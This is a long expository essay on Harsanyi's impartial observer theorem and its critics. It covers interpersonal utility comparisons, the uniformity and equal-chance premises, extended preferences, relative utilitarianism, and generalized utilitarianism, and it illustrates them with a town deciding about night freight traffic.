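The expected utility premise has the observer average everyone's utilities, and equal chance gives each person the same weight in that average. The acceptance principle ensures that the freight counts in favour of Ana and Ben and against Chandra, but doesn't determine by how much. Uniformity ensures that all observers reach the same verdict. In the last row, both observers satisfy the other three premises but reach different verdicts.

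None of the premises determines the numbers, such as whether Chandra's quiet nights are worth 0.80 or 0.95. If all observers agreed on 0.95, all four premises would hold and quiet nights would win. The theorem shows how to combine comparisons of different people's lives, but observers have to make those comparisons first.

The average gives the same ranking as the sum here, because both policies affect the same three people. The difference of 0.14 between the totals becomes about 0.047 between the averages. If the freight brought a fourth resident to the town, with a life at 0.40, the freight's total would rise from 1.74 to 2.14 while its average fell from 0.58 to 0.535. Harsanyi favoured the average but noted that the choice matters only for policies that affect the size of the population. Mongin reads Vickrey as having the sum in mind.

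### How far the theorem reaches

Harsanyi's 1955 article also contains a second result, the *aggregation theorem*, which doesn't involve an observer or changing places. In Weymark's (1991) *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, the theorem assumes that everyone's preferences over gambles satisfy the expected utility axioms, that society's preferences do too, and that a Pareto condition links the two. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version of that condition, a gamble that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone. It follows that social utility is a weighted sum, *a*₁*u*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. Under this version of the condition the weights are positive, but they needn't be equal. If Chandra's weight were 2 and the others' were 1, the freight would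 score 1.78 and quiet nights 2.40. To treat people equally, we would need a scale for comparing their well-being and a further principle that it doesn't matter who has which level. The impartial observer theorem gets its equal weights from the observer's equal chance of being each person, and its common scale from the observer's own comparisons.

Mongin accepts expected utility theory for the sake of argument but still denies that the impartial observer theorem can "bridge the whole gap from impartiality to utilitarianism". He thinks Harsanyi never justified uniformity, and that ignorance of one's position doesn't require equal probabilities. Without those two premises, Mongin can still prove that each observer ranks societies by a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. But observers may use different weights and compare people's lives differently, so two impartial observers could still disagree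 about the road.

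## Whether all observers would compare lives in the same way

Harsanyi thought that two impartial observers could disagree about the night road only if one of them knew too little psychology. If he was right, all well-informed observers would fill in the table with the same numbers, so uniformity is hardly an extra premise.

### Harsanyi's argument from psychological laws

Harsanyi assumed that the causes of people's tastes affect everybody in the same way, so that anyone with Chandra's nerves and history would lie awake too. General laws should then give a figure for how satisfied a person is, based on her circumstances and the causes of her tastes. These laws define the function he wrote as *V*(*A*, *R*). Harsanyi concludes in his 1977 book, as quoted by Mongin, that this function "must be the same for all individuals". All observers who enter Ana's circumstances and history into it will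 therefore get the same result.

His 1955 article describes how to approximate this without the laws. When two people have opposite preferences, we look for the psychological difference that explains them, then use what we know of psychology to judge how much that difference raises or lowers each person's satisfaction. For example, Chandra opposes the lorries because she sleeps lightly, and knowing this gives us some idea of how much she minds them. On Mongin's reading, Harsanyi blamed any remaining disagreement between observers on the primitive state of psychology.

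Harsanyi also relied on what he called the "similarity postulate", roughly that people under the same influences react alike. According to *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* (Gandjour, 2024), he defended it as the simplest and least arbitrary hypothesis available. That defence is reasonable, because if two people with similar nerves burn their hands on the same stove and both shout, it would be odd to suppose that one is in ten times as much pain.

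### Predicting satisfaction and preferring a life

The philosopher John Broome objected in 1993 that Harsanyi confused the causes of a preference with its objects when he argued from psychological laws. The objects of an extended preference are the positions the observer ranks, and Harsanyi's description of a position includes whatever gave its occupant her tastes. The causes of the preference are whatever makes the *observer* rank the positions as he does.

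Suppose Ana, who grew up over a shop, and Chandra, who didn't, each act as observer. Both compare keeping a shop, with a shopkeeper's upbringing, and working in a library, with a librarian's upbringing. Including an upbringing in the description of each position doesn't stop Ana's own upbringing from influencing how she ranks them. Arrow's hope that everyone would rank complete lists of a person's qualities in the same way faces the same objection. Kolm, who had argued along similar lines in 1972, replied to Broome in 1994 and was apparently not convinced. Mongin reports that Kolm was interested in how well off people are, not in which of them anyone would prefer to be. If so, Broome's objection doesn't apply to him.

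Mongin argues that even if psychological laws let every observer make the same predictions about how satisfied each person would be, predicting that a life would satisfy someone is different from preferring to live it. He adapts La Fontaine's fable of a rich, worried banker and a poor, cheerful shoemaker so that each would rather be the other. Both know exactly what each life is like, including the tastes that go with it, so they make the same predictions, but they rank the two lives in opposite orders. Neither violates the acceptance principle, which applies only when both positions belong to the same person.

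Applying the laws to the observers themselves doesn't remove the disagreement. The banker's wish to be the shoemaker also has causes, so anyone who knew the laws could predict it. Everyone would then agree about what each man prefers, but the two men would still prefer opposite things.

Harsanyi could make all observers compare lives in the same way by also assuming that an observer always prefers the position whose occupant is more satisfied. Mongin sees no reason why anyone should prefer this. A man who has stopped wanting anything his dull job can't give him may be more satisfied than a woman struggling to become a composer. An observer could know this and still prefer to be the composer.

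It is also doubtful that the laws would produce the shared predictions. Harsanyi described them as laws about how people choose, and a person's choices don't determine the unit of her scale. Two observers might predict every choice Ana and Chandra would make, including choices between gambles, without agreeing on how Chandra's satisfaction compares with Ana's. To agree, they would need laws about satisfaction itself. The similarity postulate partly fills this gap by barring observers from inventing hidden differences between people. It works well for two people who burn their hands, but helps less with Ana and Chandra, who differ in obvious ways.

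### A second observer doubles Chandra's scale

A second observer might accept the table's numbers for Ana and Ben but double Chandra's, giving her 0.08 from the freight and 1.60 from quiet nights. This has the same effect as doubling her weight. The totals become 1.78 for the freight and 2.40 for quiet nights, so the verdict reverses, even though nobody in the town has changed her preferences. Chandra still wants quiet nights and would still accept and refuse exactly the same gambles.

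The figure of 1.60 is above 1, the value for an excellent life, because the second observer thinks Chandra's life with quiet nights is better than the life the first observer called excellent. He can choose a still better life as his standard of excellence and halve all his numbers without changing his verdict.

| | First observer: freight | First observer: quiet nights | Second observer: freight | Second observer: quiet nights |
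|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Ben | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Chandra | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Total | 1.74 | 1.60 | 0.89 | 1.20 |

Both observers satisfy Harsanyi's other three premises. Multiplying Chandra's original numbers by 1.19 is enough to reverse the verdict, so the observers don't need to disagree by as much as a factor of two.

Without uniformity, each observer has his own sum, a result Mongin calls the "Many Impartial Observers" theorem. The observers are all utilitarians in the sense that each adds up everyone's utilities, but the town can't act until it decides which observer's numbers to use.

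### If the observer becomes Chandra

The banker and the shoemaker disagree because each looks at the other's life from his own point of view. An observer might avoid this by leaving his own point of view behind. If he took on Chandra's whole psychology, his own tastes could no longer affect what he found there.

But an observer who has become Chandra can no longer compare her life with Ana's. Jerome Rothenberg made this his main objection to Harsanyi in 1961, and Alfred MacKay discussed the problem again in 1986. To compare the two lives, some part of the observer must stay outside both, and that part needs its own standards, which may differ from another observer's. A machine that simulated Ana and Chandra separately would also need a way to compare the results.

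Mongin's solution avoids this problem because the observer deduces his preference without becoming anyone else. But the preference is still his own, so different observers can have different preferences.

The legal scholar Matthew Adler, in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, adds that an observer can't possibly occupy some positions. He imagines a woman called Sue Dean, born in 1980, who has to compare Cleopatra's life with Shakespeare's by asking which she would rather have. A person born in 1980 plausibly could not have been born in the first century BC or the sixteenth century AD. If so, Sue could not have been Mark Antony's lover or written *Hamlet* when Shakespeare did, and she has to say which of two impossible lives she prefers.

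Adler considers several ways round this. Sue could ignore whatever she couldn't possibly share with Cleopatra, but some of it may affect how well Cleopatra's life goes. He treats Mongin's solution as a version of this strategy, because Mongin's observer takes on only the influences that shape a person's preferences. If a mild illness had no effect on anyone's preferences, the observer would have to ignore it, even though it made life a little worse.

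Sue could instead imagine "I am Cleopatra", as an actor might. Adler replies that what we prefer in a story can differ from what we prefer in life. Sue might be more gripped by the story of an addict who dies just as she resolves to recover than by the story of a contented accountant, though she would much rather be the accountant. Sue could also compare only how the two lives feel from the inside, but then a playwright who wrote junk and believed it was *Hamlet* would count as being as well off as Shakespeare.

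### Whether one mind could survey every life

In the mid-1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised a related problem about a single person choosing between lives she might lead herself. They were criticizing theories on which a life is good for someone if she would want it for herself once fully informed. Richard Arneson held such a theory. As Voorhoeve summarizes it, a person's welfare is the satisfaction of the preferences she would have on her own behalf after ideal deliberation, carried out calmly and with all relevant information.

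Full information seems to include knowing what each life is like to live. Sobel asked how an observer could acquire this knowledge. If she samples the lives one after another, the earlier ones change how the later ones seem to her. Once she has lived in a great city, she can't find out what village life is like for someone who has known nothing else. Erasing her memory between lives would solve that problem, but she would need all the memories back to choose between the lives. It isn't clear that one mind could hold them all, or that we should trust its judgment if it did.

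Rosati emphasized the traits a person needs to appreciate a life. A devout woman and a sceptical one see different things in a life of prayer, and nobody can wholeheartedly see it both ways at once. Someone changed enough to appreciate every life might no longer be the person who asked how the lives compare, and that person could fairly wonder why the answer should matter to her.

Harsanyi's observer has an even harder job, because the lives he compares belong to different people. We can compare two wines without tasting them at the same moment, but we use the same palate for both. The observer could also consider the lives one at a time, but he would have to take on a different person's tastes for each.

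These arguments are strongest for lives with different outlooks, like those of Sen's Muslim and Hindu, and much weaker for pain and lack of sleep. A shattered leg is worse than a stubbed toe, whoever has them, and nobody needs a viewpoint that encompasses every possible life to know that. If the observers only had to compare Chandra's tiredness with Ana's, they might come fairly close to agreeing.

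### Caring about Chandra instead

Adler proposes that the observer, whom he calls a spectator, should care about people instead of imagining being them. To compare two positions of the same person, the spectator asks which he would prefer if he cared only about that person. Sue can care about Cleopatra without being her, so she can ask whether, for Cleopatra's sake, she would rather that Cleopatra died of a snakebite after her defeat or spent the rest of her life in a Roman prison.

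The change also solves another problem. Suppose two men commit the same crime, and only one goes to prison. A spectator who believes strongly in punishment might prefer to be the one in prison if he had to be one of them. That preference isn't evidence that the prisoner is better off. A spectator who cared only about the prisoner would want him to go free.

But nobody can care only about Ana and only about Chandra at the same time. So when the positions belong to different people, Adler asks the spectator simply to judge who is better off. This looks circular, because it explains facts about well-being by appeal to judgments about well-being. Adler compares it to explaining redness by how things look to normal observers, which is a familiar kind of explanation and isn't empty.

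The comparison with colour answers the charge of circularity, but normal observers mostly agree about what is red, while Adler doesn't expect spectators to agree about who is better off. They may disagree about what makes a life go well. One may value health more and another enjoyment, and a spectator who cares about somebody may even give her health more weight than she does herself. Adler's account doesn't require the spectator to follow the acceptance principle, though he offers a version that requires it, provided the person's preference is self-interested.

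Gandjour objects that Adler's account, like Harsanyi's, lets us order people's positions but not compare the strengths of their preferences. Adler does include a separate ranking of gains and losses, which covers how much better off one person is than another. But the spectators have to make those judgments too. A spectator who cares about Chandra has a reason to ask how badly the lorries affect her, but he can't work out whether to double her scale just by caring about her.

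### Combining observers who disagree

Adler suggests a *pooling rule* for cases where the spectators disagree. One person in one state counts as at least as well off as another person in another state only if every spectator thinks so. If the spectators contradict each other, the two positions are not comparable.

The rule preserves most comparisons in the night road case. The six positions make fifteen pairs, and our two observers contradict each other on only one. The first thinks Ana with the freight is better off than Chandra with quiet nights, and the second thinks the reverse. Both agree that Chandra with the freight is worst off, so leximin still selects quiet nights. Applying the same rule to their judgments about gains and losses preserves their agreement that Chandra would lose more from the freight than either Ana or Ben would gain. But they disagree about whether she would lose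 more than Ana and Ben would gain together, which determines which option has the greater utilitarian sum.

With many observers, the rule could leave many more comparisons undecided, because any one observer can block a comparison. Adler answers that the spectators should be well-informed and rational, and that if facts about well-being consist in what such spectators agree on, there may be no fact where they disagree. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, also allows for gaps, using an ordering that ranks only some pairs of psychological and physical states. He argues that this fits our intuitions about comparing people.

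The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Harvey Lederman are less willing to leave comparisons unsettled. Combining the observers' rankings into one complete ranking raises the same difficulty as combining voters' rankings. After considering several responses, they recommend looking for rules that violate Arrow's independence condition. Under this condition, the comparison between Ana's position and Chandra's may depend only on how the observers rank those two positions. Adler accepts the condition and asks what relevant information it could exclude.

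It could exclude information about how far apart the observers think the two positions are. Suppose one observer puts Ana just above Chandra, while another puts Chandra far above Ana, with twenty other lives in between. A rule like Borda's would give the second judgment more weight, which seems sensible. But the result would depend on which lives were on the list, just as the Borda count for the road depended on the bypass. If we added twenty slightly different shopkeepers whom the first observer ranks between Ana and Chandra, his judgment would count for much more, though he hadn't changed his opinion of Ana and Chandra.

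Pattanaik had suggested another method in 1968, which was to treat each observer's moral ranking as if it were a person's preferences and apply Harsanyi's aggregation theorem to the observers. Mongin doubts that unanimity should settle moral questions as directly as this requires, and he notes that the method fails if the observers also assign different probabilities to being each person. Even when the method works, it gives only a weighted sum of the observers' verdicts and doesn't determine the weights. To add the verdicts, we would have to compare the observers' scales, just as we had to compare Ana's scale with Chandra's.

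### Treating well-being as a matter of fact

Perhaps the problem comes from asking what anyone would *prefer*. "Ana with quiet nights is better off than Chandra with the freight" is a claim about how well off Ana and Chandra are, not about which of them anyone would rather be. If well-being is objective, informed observers should agree about it, and Harsanyi's psychological laws could help them. Mongin thinks this is the most promising approach for Arrow and Kolm, and the only way to save Harsanyi's claim that comparisons are uniform.

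In *Extended preferences*, Broome (1998) reaches a similar position by attacking *ordinalism*, the view that people's preferences are our only source of information about their well-being. Some ordinalists had hoped to compare different people's well-being using extended preferences. Broome argues that they can't, and that we should reject ordinalism because it rules out such comparisons.

The argument is persuasive because some comparisons are too obvious to give up. Greaves and Lederman point out that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, and that the gap between them was bigger than the gap between a child with an extra scoop of ice cream and a child without one. A theory that can't accommodate this is flawed. In an earlier paper, *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (2016), Greaves and Lederman find extended preferences less mysterious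 than critics had supposed, but still not a promising basis for comparing people's well-being.

This repair would seriously weaken Harsanyi's argument. He derives the sum in his theorem from the expected utility axioms, which are conditions on preferences. If the numbers measure well-being directly, the axioms no longer determine how to combine them, and we need a separate argument for maximizing average well-being rather than, say, giving priority to the worst-off. The acceptance principle also needs a new defence, because people can prefer what is worse for them. Mongin concludes that what remains is no longer really a theorem, and that anyone who accepts objective well-being would do better to argue for a moral view more directly.

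Objective well-being may also be hard to measure. Two observers could agree that sleep, health and income all matter and still disagree about how much sleep is worth a week's earnings. Unlike the banker and the shoemaker, they would be contradicting each other, so at least one of them would be wrong. But they might have no way to find out which, so the town would be left with two different tables.

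### Giving everyone the same scale

We could also decide how people's scales compare instead of trying to discover it. *Relative utilitarianism* gives each person's best outcome the value 1 and her worst the value 0, calculates the values in between from her choices over gambles, and adds up everyone's values for each outcome. Every observer who knows people's preferences will then get the same totals, without having to imagine being anyone.

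Karni and Weymark (2023), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, defend this rule by adding one axiom to Harsanyi's aggregation theorem. They measure the strength of Ana's preference for *p* over *q* by how much *p* improves her chance of her best outcome. If *p* is as good for her as a 0.7 chance of her best outcome and a 0.3 chance of her worst, and *q* is as good as an even chance of either, the strength is 0.2. Under the new axiom, Impartiality, society should be indifferent between *p* and *q* when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everybody else is indifferent.

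The aggregation theorem already gives society a weighted sum, so only the weights remain to be settled. Take a case in which only Ana and Chandra disagree, each with strength *d*. Moving from Chandra's favourite to Ana's changes the weighted sum by *a*₁*d* − *a*₃*d*, where *a*₁ is Ana's weight and *a*₃ is Chandra's. Society is indifferent, so this change must be zero, and the two weights must be equal. The same argument works for any other pair, so everyone has the same weight. (To guarantee that such cases exist, Karni and Weymark assume that for each person there is some choice between gambles that matters to nobody else. With three people, that takes at least four possible outcomes.)

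When the rule is applied to only two outcomes, it ignores how strongly each person prefers one to the other. Suppose the only possibilities for the night road are the freight and quiet nights. Ana and Ben each get 1 from the freight and 0 from quiet nights, and Chandra gets the reverse, so the freight wins by 2 to 1. This is a majority vote, and the result would be the same if the lorries only mildly annoyed Chandra.

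Suppose the bypass is now an option too, and that it would nearly ruin Ana's shop. On her new scale, the freight is worth 1, quiet nights 0.8 and the bypass 0. For Ben, the bypass is worth 1, the freight 0.3 and quiet nights 0. For Chandra, quiet nights are worth 1, the bypass 0.5 and the freight 0. The totals are now 1.3 for the freight, 1.8 for quiet nights and 1.5 for the bypass. Quiet nights now beat the freight, although nobody has changed their mind about either.

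A defender can avoid such reversals by fixing each person's scale in advance, using the best and worst outcomes that could happen to anybody. Adding a bypass to the agenda would then make no difference. But fixing the scales this way assumes that the step from worst to best counts equally for everyone. Gandjour reports that Ruth Weintraub objected to a similar assumption in Donald Davidson's work. Davidson held that we already compare other people's desires with our own whenever we interpret what they do. Weintraub replied that interpretation only forces us to give everyone the same range of utilities, which doesn't show that their desires are equally intense.

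Karni and Weymark call their choice of scale a normative judgment and don't claim to have measured intensity. They say one could just as well double one person's strengths of preference or cube another's. They give no moral weight to differences in how sensitive people are. That is a defensible way to treat people equally, and it would stop the second observer from doubling Chandra's scale. But it would stop him even if he were right that the lorries hurt her twice as much as the first observer thought.

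## Whether the chance of being anyone justifies adding up interests

Suppose every observer accepts the numbers in the night-road table. Harsanyi's observer, with a one-third chance of being in each position, has an expected utility of 0.58 with the freight and about 0.53 with quiet nights, so Harsanyi would advise the town to let the lorries in. Many of his critics would accept the numbers but reject the advice. They doubt that ignorance gives anyone a one-third chance of being in each position, that numbers taken from gambles are the right things to add, or that a gamble over who to be is a good model of fairness between people who already exist.

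### Where the equal chances come from

Harsanyi moves from impartiality to ignorance, and then from ignorance to equal chances. Mongin finds neither step compelling and thinks the second is especially easy to attack. A man who wakes up in a strange town has no reason to think he is nearer the station than the river, but he also has no reason to think the two are equally likely. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls made the same complaint about the observer, writing in a passage Mongin quotes that the assumption of an equal chance "is not founded upon known features of one's society".

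Rawls concluded that people behind the veil of ignorance shouldn't use probabilities. He thought Harsanyi's reliance on expected utility would lead the observer to gamble with the basic institutions of society, as Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark explain in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*. The people behind Rawls's veil first secure equal liberties and fair opportunities for everyone. They then make the prospects of the worst-off group as good as possible, measured by goods such as income and power.

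Harsanyi answered in 1975 that a rule based only on the worst-off leads to bad decisions. He later added that a government that followed it strictly might provoke a civil war. Fleurbaey and colleagues point out that economists have often used the rule to calculate how much to tax the rich without getting extreme results, because very high taxes would discourage work and leave less for the poor. They add that other policies based on the rule might still have extreme consequences. Harsanyi's general complaint is fair, and it resembles Arrow's about leximin.

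But an observer can reject Rawls's rule without accepting equal chances. Mongin's observer uses his own probabilities. Many theorists who treat probability as a degree of belief allow a person any starting beliefs that are consistent with each other. We can infer this observer's beliefs by comparing two sets of his preferences. The first set is over gambles that specify his chance of being each person, and it shows how he values each life. The second is over prospects that specify what each person would get, but not his chance of being any of them. Suppose the first set has put Ana's and Chandra's lives on one scale. If he would then give up at most 0.10 for Ana to gain 0.05 for Chandra without being told the odds, he must think he is twice as likely to be Chandra as Ana.

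Mongin proves that observer *i* then ranks societies by

*w*ᵢ(*x*) = *p*ᵢ(1)*u*ᵢ₁(*x*) + … + *p*ᵢ(*n*)*u*ᵢₙ(*x*),

where *p*ᵢ(*j*) is how likely *i* thinks he is to be *j*, and *u*ᵢⱼ(*x*) is the value he gives to *j*'s position. This is still a sum, but the weights can be unequal and can differ between observers. An observer who gives Ana and Ben the same chance will prefer quiet nights once he puts his chance of being Chandra above about 0.372. One-third is 0.333, so he doesn't need to be very lopsided.

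Mongin also considers an observer who relies on frequencies. Harsanyi credits his observer with knowing what causes people's tastes, so the observer may also know how common those causes are. If many people have nerves like Chandra's and few have a temperament like Ben's, the observer should expect to end up with nerves like Chandra's. The weights would then be unequal for objective reasons.

Harsanyi's followers have a good reply if they stop treating the equal chance as an estimate. The lottery is imaginary, so whoever imagines it can set the odds, just as we can stipulate a fair die in a textbook problem. They set equal odds because they think everybody should count equally. Ben could fairly object to an observer who gave his interests less weight because temperaments like his are rare.

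Mongin objects that, on this reading, the premise "begs too much of the conclusion", though he has nothing against equal treatment as a moral principle. Harsanyi hoped to derive a moral rule from prudence under ignorance, but the reply takes the equal weights from a moral conviction that we had before we imagined any lottery. Someone who shares the conviction can still use the theorem, but not to persuade anyone who thinks some people's interests matter more.

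### Whether gambles measure well-being

Given an equal chance of being anyone, the observer adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, whereas utilitarians want to add up well-being. Amartya Sen argued in 1976 that these may be different quantities, and John Weymark formalized the argument in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*.

Dora's choices between gambles gave tea the value 0.7, with coffee at 1 and water at 0. We can rank her gambles by averaging these numbers. But suppose we cube the value of every gamble and every drink. Tea is now worth 0.343, and an even chance of coffee or water is worth 0.5 cubed, or 0.125. Dora's ranking hasn't changed, because cubing preserves order. We can no longer find the value of a gamble by averaging the values of its prizes, but we can't infer from her preferences that her *well-being* must follow that rule.

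If people's well-being is the cube of their utility, Harsanyi's observer adds up the cube roots of their well-being. Fleurbaey and colleagues use this example to show that the same social ranking can be written as a sum of utilities or as a sum of something else, depending on how we choose to represent people's preferences.

In "Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Is Not a Utilitarian", a chapter in the volume edited by Fleurbaey and colleagues, the economist John Roemer gives a more concrete case. Alicia cares only about her own welfare, and an amount of cash *x* gives her a welfare of √*x*, so 100 gives her 10. An even chance of 100 or nothing gives her a welfare of √50, or about 7.1, which is more than 5, the average of 10 and 0. Roemer suggests that she is usually miserable and that gambling cheers her up.

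Because Alicia wants as much welfare as possible, she always picks the gamble with the highest average amount of cash. Her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for cash is therefore the amount of cash. Bogdan is exactly like her. An observer who has an equal chance of being either, and who treats their cash alike, will maximize their average cash.

Suppose Harsanyi's observer can give 100 to Alicia and nothing to Bogdan, or 45 to each. Average cash is 50 in the first case and 45 in the second, so he gives everything to Alicia. But average welfare is 5 in the first case and about 6.7 in the second, so a utilitarian would give them 45 each. Giving Alicia and Bogdan different weights doesn't solve the problem, because a weight only multiplies a person's cash by a constant, and no constant turns every amount of cash into its square root. The observer could pick his weights after seeing the options,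 but then we could make his formula fit almost any choice, so it would be uninformative.

Alicia isn't a utilitarian about her own possible futures either. Suppose 100 in cash will go to either her or Bogdan, with equal chances, and they can agree in advance to share it. Sharing equally would raise her average welfare across the two outcomes from 5 to about 7.1. Yet she doesn't care whether they agree to share, because she gets an average of 50 in cash either way.

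A defender of Harsanyi could reply that Alicia's excitement is part of what she gets from gambling, so winning 100 is a different prize from being handed 100 and should have a different utility. That seems fair about Alicia, but Roemer mentions excitement as only one way her choices might not match her welfare.

Greaves gives a more general reply in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Roemer simply states that Alicia's welfare is √*x*, so going from 0 to 25 does as much for her as going from 25 to 100. We understand well enough what it means for 100 to be better for her than 25, but it is much less clear what makes those two steps equal, if it isn't how she would gamble.

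Greaves calls the critique that Harsanyi confused utility with well-being "a semantic storm in a teacup". Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum up the good and bad tendencies of an act for each person, but he didn't justify summing. Greaves suspects that when he and his successors talked about happiness or well-being, nothing settled which scale they meant. Their words could have referred to any of several scales that put a person's outcomes in the same order. On this view, there was no exact quantity for Harsanyi to confuse with utility. He proposed one way to make the utilitarian claim exact and then argued that the claim was true.

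This would explain why Sen and Harsanyi never resolved their disagreement. Sen wrote an imaginary conversation in which one speaker asks what the other's welfare numbers stand for, if they aren't von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers. The other answers that they reflect his own views about people's welfare, formed by introspection. Harsanyi thought Sen was proposing to act like a utilitarian while using words that hid the fact. Greaves suggests that Harsanyi may have wanted a way to measure any quantity before he would discuss it, while Sen thought we could understand well-being without one. She rejects both views, because an idea can make sense before anyone can measure it, but feeling that we understand an idea doesn't guarantee that it is exact.

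Greaves seems right that much of the dispute is over the word "utilitarian". The observer ranks the two road policies the same way whether or not we call him a utilitarian, and anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises is committed to that ranking. But some utilitarians have an independent measure in mind, such as how pleasant each moment feels. Roemer's example should worry them, because the observer may recommend something that lowers the total they care about. They can't use Harsanyi's theorem unless they show that people's choices between gambles track that measure.

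### Whose attitude to risk counts

Harsanyi's argument involves two kinds of risk. The observer doesn't know who he will be, and the person he turns out to be may face risks of her own, such as a policy that might eliminate her job. Harsanyi combines these into one overall set of chances. Pattanaik objected in 1968 that doing so would "combine attitudes to risk of more than one person", as quoted by Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009) in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*.

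They show why this matters with an example in which Dora and Emil might each get some share of a field. The observer thinks any given share is equally good for both, so he doesn't mind whether he is Dora with half the field or Emil with half. But Dora finds an even chance of the whole field or nothing exactly as good as getting half for sure, while Emil is more cautious and finds it only as good as getting a third for sure.

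Suppose the whole field is worth 1 to each of them and having none of it is worth 0. The gamble is then worth 0.5 to both, so half the field must be worth 0.5 to Dora and a third must be worth 0.5 to Emil. But the observer thinks a third is as good for Dora as it is for Emil, so it must also be worth 0.5 to her. A third of the field would then be worth as much to her as half, which is false, since she wants more land. Harsanyi's observer therefore can't hold this ordinary combination of views.

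Harsanyi could reply by telling him to change his mind about the shares. Perhaps Emil settles for a third because the first third does so much for him. If so, Emil is better off with half a field than Dora is with half a field, and there is no contradiction. This is plausible if Emil needs a third of the field to feed his family, but less so if he benefits from land just as much as Dora does and simply hates uncertainty. The reply works only if attitudes to risk measure how much people benefit from things, which Sen denied.

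Pattanaik also asked how to scale one person's utilities against another's. Hammond settles this by letting the observer choose his chances of being each person. But the observer must still rank all the gambles by expected utility, so if he respects Dora's and Emil's different attitudes to risk, he can't also think that equal shares are equally good for them.

### One machine and two patients

The economist Peter Diamond raised a different problem in 1967. Suppose Dora and Emil both need a kidney machine, but the hospital has only one. Whoever gets it will have a life worth 0.9, and the other will have a life worth 0.1. The hospital can give the machine to Dora or toss a coin for it.

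If the hospital gives it to Dora, the observer has an even chance of being Dora at 0.9 or Emil at 0.1, which averages 0.5. If the hospital tosses a coin, he has an even chance of 0.9 or 0.1 whoever he is, which also averages 0.5. So Harsanyi's observer doesn't care which the hospital does. Diamond, who first used this kind of example against Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, thought a fair-minded person might well prefer the coin, because it gives both patients a chance. People often settle such things by lottery, including who gets a school place and who has to fight in a war.

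Harsanyi doubted that lotteries make anything fairer. He also argued in 1975 that even if they do, we don't need another one, because "the great lottery of (pre-)life" has already given every child an equal chance of being anyone.

This is a poor answer to give Emil, because no such lottery ever took place. Even if we imagine one, Emil wasn't waiting somewhere to find out whether he would be Dora, and he wants a chance of getting the machine as himself.

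Broome has a better reply, which Grant and colleagues mention. He counts the way people get things as part of what happens to them. Losing a fair toss may then be less bad for Emil than never having had a chance. If losing the toss leaves him at 0.15 rather than 0.1, the toss averages 0.525 and the observer prefers it, without giving up expected utility. The danger is that we could rescue the theory from any counterexample by redescribing the outcomes. Redescribing them seems reasonable here, since people who get passed over do mind. But Broome's reply makes the coin valuable only if the unfairness is bad for Emil, and some people would want to toss it even if he never found out.

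### A theorem with two kinds of risk

Grant and colleagues deal with the field and the kidney machine together. They call the observer's imaginary risk of being one person or another an *accident of birth*, and the real risks people face in their lives *life chances*. Their observer needn't treat these two kinds of risk alike.

They keep the acceptance principle and the expected utility axiom about mixing a third gamble into two others, which is known as *independence*. But they apply independence only to the risks each party actually faces. Dora must obey it for her life chances, and the observer must obey it for accidents of birth. (They also assume that whenever one person prefers a certain gamble to another, somebody else prefers the reverse. Without disagreement, nobody would need an observer.)

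Let *z*ⱼ be the observer's chance of being person *j*, and let *U*ⱼ(ℓ) be *j*'s own expected utility from the real-life gamble ℓ. Grant and colleagues prove that the observer ranks gambles by

*V*(*z*, ℓ) = *z*₁φ₁(*U*₁(ℓ)) + … + *z*ₙφₙ(*U*ₙ(ℓ)).

Each φⱼ is an increasing function that converts *j*'s utility into the observer's. Harsanyi's rule is the special case in which every φⱼ is a straight line. If every person has the same φ and the chances are equal, the observer adds up φ(*U*) where Harsanyi would add up *U*. Economists call such rules *generalized utilitarianism*.

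Now let φ be the square root. Its curve gets flatter as it rises, so a given gain counts for more when it goes to someone who starts lower. If the hospital gives Dora the machine, the observer's value is (√0.9 + √0.1) ÷ 2, or about 0.63. If it tosses a coin, each patient has an expected utility of 0.5 before the toss, so the observer's value is √0.5, or about 0.71, and he prefers the coin. Grant and colleagues prove that the observer prefers life chances to accidents of birth exactly when every φⱼ is *concave*, which means it curves like the square root or is a straight line.

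The same φ reverses the ranking of the two night road policies. It also makes a third option look attractive, where the town tosses a coin to choose between them. Before the toss, Ana's expected utility is 0.60, Ben's is 0.65 and Chandra's is 0.42.

| | Sum of *U* | Sum of √*U* |
|---|---|---|
| Night freight | 1.74 | 2.04 |
| Quiet nights | 1.60 | 2.15 |
| Coin toss between them | 1.67 | 2.23 |

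The figures 2.04 and 2.15 appeared earlier, for an observer who knew only levels. Here the observer knows everyone's gains and losses exactly. He uses the square root because he would rather people face a risk in their lives than have who they are determine whether their lives are good or bad.

The observer can't apply the square root to just any set of numbers. If we added 10 to all six entries in the night-road table and then took square roots, the freight would win again, by about 9.76 to 9.74. An observer who moves the zero must therefore change φ to match. He can work out how from his preferences about accidents of birth, because they fix everyone's φ(*U*), apart from one common choice of zero and unit.

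The last row of the table is also a problem for him. Suppose the town tosses the coin and gets the freight. Chandra is now at 0.04 for certain, and by the same three sums, the observer should toss again. The same would be true if the coin had come up quiet nights. To accept any result, the observer has to remember that Chandra has already had her chance, but the formula counts only future chances.

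In the field example, the observer can use a different φ for each person. Suppose Dora's φ leaves her utilities unchanged and Emil's turns 0.5 into one-third. The observer can then say that a third of the field is equally good for both, and that the gamble is worth 0.5 if he faces it as Dora but only one-third if he faces it as Emil, as we would expect if Emil is the more nervous of the two.

Harsanyi excluded all of this by applying independence to every gamble, including ones that mix accidents of birth with life chances. Grant and colleagues show that his rule follows again if the observer is indifferent between the two kinds of risk. Harsanyi and Diamond disagreed about whether the observer should be indifferent between them. A person can be consistent about the risks he faces himself and still think that a real chance is worth more to Emil than an imaginary one.

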